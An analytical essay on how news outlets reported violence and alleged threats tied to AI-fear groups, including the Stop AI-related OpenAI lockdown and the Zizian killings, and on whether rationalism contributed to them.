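On 21 November 2025 OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside. According to a message on its internal Slack, a man from Stop AI had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees". Shortly before 11 that morning, someone had called 911 about a man alledgedly making threats near the company's offices, and someone on a police scanner recording alleged that he might have bought weapons. WIRED's *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices* reported these events without naming the man, and quoted a senior member of OpenAI's security team who saw "no indication of active threat activity".

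The next day, Stop AI identified him as Kirchner, its co-founder. The group alleged that he had assaulted a member who refused him access to its money, and that he had made statements renouncing nonviolence. It said the member feared he might get a weapon and use it against AI developers. Stop AI said it had expelled Kirchner, told the police about its concerns and warned the companies. It also said it knew of no specific threat and had not believed he had a weapon when it last heard from him, the night before the lockdown. On the morning of the lockdown, members found his home unlocked and empty.

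The established facts are more limited. Kirchner missed a court hearing on his trespassing charges that day, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest. He disappeared and was still missing in July 2026. No attack on the offices followed. No court has tested the allegations of assault or threats, and he has not been present to answer them.

The Standard's report of 2 December, by Shugerman and Jonah Owen Lamb, ran under the headline "Cops still searching for 'volatile' activist whose death threats shut down OpenAI office". In the passage that Techdirt quotes, the reporters carefully attributed the claim that he had threatened to "murder people" to "callers who notified police". The headline omits that attribution and presents the threats as fact. It does put "volatile" in quotation marks, and the word probably comes from Stop AI's own statement. Nine days later the Standard published another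 story on the subject, "Can you fight the AI apocalypse without losing your mind?", whose headline draws attention to the activists' mental health before readers have seen their argument.

Weiss-Blatt thinks the argument itself is dangerous because a vulnerable person may conclude that, if extinction is close, almost any act is a small sacrifice. Her best evidence is the activists' own writing. In September 2024 Reichstadter posted that if people treated AGI developers with precautions to match the danger they posed, "many would have a bullet put through their head". That post is hard to reconcile with Stop AI's later claim that it "has always adhered to nonviolent activism".

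Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups, and that ignoring their concerns can feed resentment. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's current leaders, said that nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do". The events behind the lockdown give her claim some support, because Kirchner's own colleagues were among those who raised the alarm about him.

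The dispute became more urgent in April 2026, when police accused a 20-year-old, Daniel Moreno-Gama, of trying to firebomb Altman's home. He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. He had also asked on Stop AI's forum whether talk of violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after being told it would. Both groups said he had never been a member. A forum ban has no effect on someone who leaves on his own, and two cases are too few to show whether these groups push people towards violence or hold them back.

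### More than 100, or hundreds

In July 2026 protesters gathered at OpenAI's headquarters and marched to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Standard put the crowd at more than 100, according to a summary of its report. Mission Local put it at "hundreds" in the headline of a photo essay, *Photos* (Hunter, 2026). Both can be true, but "hundreds" makes the protest sound more like a movement. By either count, more people came than Stop AI had ever had as members.

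By then some of the activists had turned to politicians for support. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) covered an October rally outside OpenAI, part of a nationwide protest that asked Congress to regulate AI and freeze its rapid development. Kaufmyn had told Gazetteer SF in June that she hoped to win over the city's supervisors, especially their president, Rafael Mandelman, whom she knew from City College.

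## Crime reporting on the Zizian case

Two killings on opposite sides of the country made the Zizians national news five weeks before a separate group, Stop AI, chained OpenAI's doors in February 2025. The suspects, like the protesters, came from circles that feared AI, and reporters had to decide how far to attribute the violence to that fear.

### From a rent dispute to a border shooting

Ziz LaSota moved to the Bay Area in 2016 because she felt it was "sort of" her destiny, according to PinkNews' *Who are the Zizians* (2025). She went to rationalist events, then fell out with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley organisation that runs workshops on reasoning. WHYY's *A Vermont border agent’s death was the latest violence* describes what followed. In 2019 LaSota and three others, wearing masks, blocked the exits of a property where CFAR alumni were meeting and handed out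 fliers attacking the organisation. They said they were protesting against sexual misconduct. Sheriff's deputies called in a SWAT team. The resulting criminal case was still pending in August 2022, when the Coast Guard answered a report that LaSota had fallen from a boat in San Francisco Bay. Her mother confirmed the death, but LaSota was alive.

By that autumn she and several others were living in vans and box trucks on land in Vallejo, about 30 miles north of San Francisco. The owner, Curtis Lind, had sued for unpaid rent. By his account, a group of people attacked him on 15 November 2022. They put a samurai sword through his chest and blinded him in one eye. Lind shot two of them, killing one, Emma Borhanian.

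On 31 December 2022, someone shot and killed Richard and Rita Zajko at their home in Pennsylvania. Their daughter Michelle had got to know LaSota that year.

Open Vallejo's *Man killed in Vallejo was main witness in upcoming murder trial* (2025) reported that Lind recovered and became the main witness against two of his former tenants. On 17 January 2025 someone stabbed him to death outside his property. Three days later Border Patrol agent David Maland stopped a car in Vermont, near the Canadian border. The shootout that followed killed Maland and Ophelia Bauckholt, one of the two people in the car, and wounded the other, Teresa Youngblut.

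Most outlets correctly count six deaths, but the total is easy to misread because two of the dead were the group's own associates. Lind shot Borhanian, and a Border Patrol agent shot Bauckholt. Byron (2025) wrote in *The Trans Cult Who Believes AI Will Either Save Us* that the Vermont shootout "raised the group's body count to six", a phrase that usually refers to victims. The summary of *Zizians* (Kay, 2026), a review of Andy Ngo's book on the case, gives eight deaths.

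### Charges and pleas

By late 2026, five people faced murder charges. As far as the published record shows, none had been convicted of a killing.

Prosecutors charged two of Lind's former tenants with trying to kill him and with murdering Borhanian, on the theory that the attack caused her death even though Lind fired the shot. Their trial is due to begin in January 2027, after long delays over whether one of them was fit to stand trial.

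The third is Maximilian Snyder, who was a 22-year-old computer scientist when he was arrested. Prosecutors allege that he lay in wait for Lind and killed him to stop him from testifying, according to Open Vallejo's *Man accused of killing witness in Vallejo could face death penalty* (2025). Snyder pleaded not guilty that March (Hopkins, 2025).

Youngblut denies murdering Maland, and federal prosecutors want the death penalty. Most early reports relied on law enforcement for their account of the traffic stop. In July 2026 Youngblut's lawyer wrote that there were reasons to question the "accuracy and forthrightness" of that account (Keays, 2026, *‘Substantial concerns’*). He had waited 18 months for the government's evidence and received little of it. He also feared that officers might delete material from their personal phones (Vermont Business Magazine, 2026, *Defense seeks court order directing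 preservation of evidence*). In September the court held its first hearing in more than a year (Keays, 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*). No jury has yet tested either version, and a defence lawyer's job includes raising doubts about the prosecution's case.

Michelle Zajko became the fifth in June 2026, when Pennsylvania charged her with killing her parents. The prosecutor does not believe she acted alone (Ramer, *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings*). Zajko had denied the killings a year earlier in a 20-page letter from a Maryland jail, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted.

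LaSota is not one of the five, and prosecutors have not accused her of murder. Police arrested her in Maryland in February 2025, and a federal grand jury later indicted her for possessing guns while a fugitive. She pleaded not guilty. *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) reported in November 2026 that she would act as her own lawyer.

The masked protest of 2019 led to one conviction in 2026, after one of the four protesters pleaded no contest to misdemeanours. That protester says they had left the group before the attack on Lind.

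### Who did the local reporting

Vallejo is in the Bay Area, which the Standard covers, and a case involving rationalists, AI and a murdered witness would have suited both its technology and crime reporters. But the local reporting that other outlets picked up came from elsewhere. The Vermont site VTDigger, for instance, republished Hopkins's court report from the Vallejo newsroom. Other outlets' accounts do not mention the Standard's reports on the case, so it is unclear what the Standard established for itself or how it described the group's link to AI risk. Coverage by neighbouring newsrooms does show the choices that any Bay Area newsroom faced.

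Open Vallejo kept its headlines to the events in court, mentioning a man "accused of killing witness" and a possible death sentence. The headlines covered what the state alleged and nothing about anyone's philosophy. On the same day, the San Francisco news site SFist ran *Two Linked to Alleged Vallejo Vegan Cult With Violent History Arrested* (2025). Neighbours had nicknamed the group "The Cult", so the word had a local source. But the article then described two "alleged associates" who were in custody "for murdering" Lind and Maland. The reporter qualified the suspects' link to the group but carelessly stated as fact that they had killed people, which is the more serious claim and the one a court has to decide.

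### Did rationalism make such a group more likely?

Read, who writes a newsletter on internet culture, is among those who think rationalism fosters groups of this kind. Part of the argument is that ordinary limits can start to look like cowardice if everyone's survival is at stake. LaSota called AI's threat to humanity the most important problem in the world and said she would sacrifice everything for her goals. The group also drew on timeless decision theory, Eliezer Yudkowsky's account of rational choice, and took it to require absolute resistance to blackmail and other wrongs. This belief would make its members hard to evict, because they would think giving in was a mistake whatever the consequences of resisting.

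The other part is about social habits, and the best evidence comes from Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, which was written by a rationalist. The author interviewed ten people with ties to the Zizians or to two other troubled groups, Black Lotus and Leverage Research. The author found most of the community "remarkably functional", with a good deal of mutual support, but still put some of the blame for the troubled groups on rationalism. That judgement carries weight because the author is criticising their own community. The author's closeness to the subject is also a weakness, as the author acknowledges, since the interviewees included former partners and the father of a friend of the author's child.

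Ten interviews can show how such a group forms and what belonging to one felt like, but they are much weaker evidence that rationalists produce more of these groups than other people do. The author looked for people from groups that had gone wrong, and the article has no comparable interviews from other communities, such as Bay Area meditation centres. The region has produced a lot of cults since the 1960s, so location may explain some of the effect. Rationalists also write publicly and at length about their own failures, which makes them easier to count.

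Those who reject the link can point to a real break between LaSota and the community. The Wall Street Journal reported the expulsion under the headline *A Silicon Valley Intellectual Society Kicked Them Out*. CFAR stopped inviting LaSota to events after staff raised concerns. Someone in the community then published a warning site, *The Zizians*, which described "a peculiar online cult" in the Bay Area years before the first killing.

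But the break came late. CFAR's co-founder Anna Salamon had tried to keep LaSota out of one programme, but a committee overruled her. Expelling LaSota also did little to stop the ideas from spreading. Bauckholt took an interest in rationalism after a CFAR event in 2019, the year of the masked protest. According to Leslie, Snyder never met LaSota but read her blog.

Other beliefs clearly mattered too. The group's members were radical vegans who regarded eating meat as a grave crime. LaSota taught that the two halves of a brain can be separate people with different genders and different morals. Rationalists did not teach her that, though their habit of taking strange arguments seriously may have made people more receptive to it.

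The prosecutors' allegations give the least support to explanations based on AI. The first attack followed a quarrel over rent, and Lind was allegedly killed to silence him as a witness. The Vermont shooting began with a traffic stop. None of the victims built AI. The Inquirer described the members as "united by a belief" that unregulated AI could destroy humanity. That belief may well have brought many of them together, but it does much less to explain why anyone would kill a landlord.

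The podcaster Robert Evans, who made a four-part series on the case, argued that rationalism is not a cult but can be fertile ground for one, according to *Rationalism and EA on the Behind the Bastards podcast*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The evidence fits this modest criticism, and so does the way some rationalists responded. *Thread for Sense-Making on Recent Murders and How to Sanely Respond*, a LessWrong post, began by acknowledging that the people accused had taken part in "aspiring rationalist spaces", rather than disowning them.

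### "Cult" and "rationalist" in headlines

Most headlines used the word "cult" but put different adjectives before it. SFist chose "vegan", Byron's headline in The Nation had "trans", and Kay's in Quillette had "rationalist death". All three describe something true about at least some members. But each also implies an explanation, so a reader who sees only one of these headlines will suspect only one cause. PinkNews blamed right-wing media for the phrase "transgender vegan cult", yet The Nation, a left-wing magazine, also used "trans" in its headline, and its article criticised right-wing outlets for hinting that the violence was linked to members being trans.

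The word "cult" suggests a leader who gives orders and followers who obey. Some evidence supports this. Daniel Blank, whom police arrested with LaSota, had not spoken to his parents for about two years, and his father told The Wall Street Journal, "I think he's programmed by the cult." But the people called Zizians don't use the name and deny having a leader. Zajko wrote that she and her friends "aren't a murder cult", though she would have reason to write that even if it were false. In the newsletter iosphere, a reporter who has covered the case calls them "disunited" and thinks they could be anything from a murder cult to the victims of a witch hunt. The Associated Press's term, "cultlike", reflects some of this doubt. Fenton's "alleged Zizian cult leader" leaves it unclear whether the allegation covers the leadership, the cult or both.

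The group came out of the rationalist community but was no longer part of it by 2025, so the label "rationalist" is accurate only about its origins. The iosphere newsletter covers both facts in three words by saying that the group's members "split off from" the rationalists.

Careful writing can still appear under a blunt headline. The Asterisk article uses "dysfunctional" to avoid arguing over what counts as a cult, but its title is "Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?" Evans stressed that rationalism isn't a cult, but the title of the first episode in his series says Harry Potter fan fiction inspired a "death cult". The Standard's headline about Sam Kirchner's alleged death threats had the same fault.

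A subtler problem is that reporters took the group's name and much of its background from one side of a bitter quarrel. To explain the group, Read relied on documents "assembled by Rationalists and fellow travelers", because those were what existed. A rationalist also coined the name "Zizians", in an anonymous attack on the group after the 2019 protest. The attack was right to warn about the group, which makes it tempting to trust its other claims as well.

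Coverage also drew complaints for leaving the Zizians out. When The New York Times profiled the rationalists in August 2025, SFist's *NYT Gives Some Slightly Better PR to Berkeley Rationalist Group* (2025) called it "strange" that the article didn't mention the Zizians, whom the Times had covered thoroughly a month earlier. SFist has a point about an article on the movement's influence, since the Zizian case was the most serious harm anyone had connected with the movement. It would be less reasonable to expect every story about a rationalist who works on AI safety to mention the case.

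### Five defendants and everyone else

Crime reports are good at establishing who knew whom, what the police found and what the state says it can prove. In this case they showed that Snyder and Youngblut appear to have applied for a marriage licence together, which is a stronger link between the killings in Vallejo and Vermont than a shared philosophy would be. They can also show what a defendant believed, if the defendant wrote it down.

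Crime reports on the Zizian case cannot show how common violence is among people who worry about AI, because that requires also counting the people who worry and hurt nobody. The rate depends almost entirely on who is included. Five defendants out of 500 people would be 1%, while five out of a million would be one in 200,000. The five do not appear to have been among the few hundred people who, by The New Yorker's estimate, work full time to prevent an AI catastrophe, so that estimate does not justify the first calculation. The second is closer to the question most readers have in mind, but even that figure means nothing until someone compares it with the rate among similar people who never think about AI.

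Prosecutors also connect the five through friendships, shared housing and one blog, so together they provide little more statistical evidence than a single case would. Adding Kirchner, whose alleged threats no court has tested, or the man accused of trying to firebomb Sam Altman's home would not help, because reporters also found them by starting from an alleged crime. A fair test would be to choose a group first, perhaps everyone who attended a CFAR workshop in a given year, and then count the violent crimes its members committed over the next decade.
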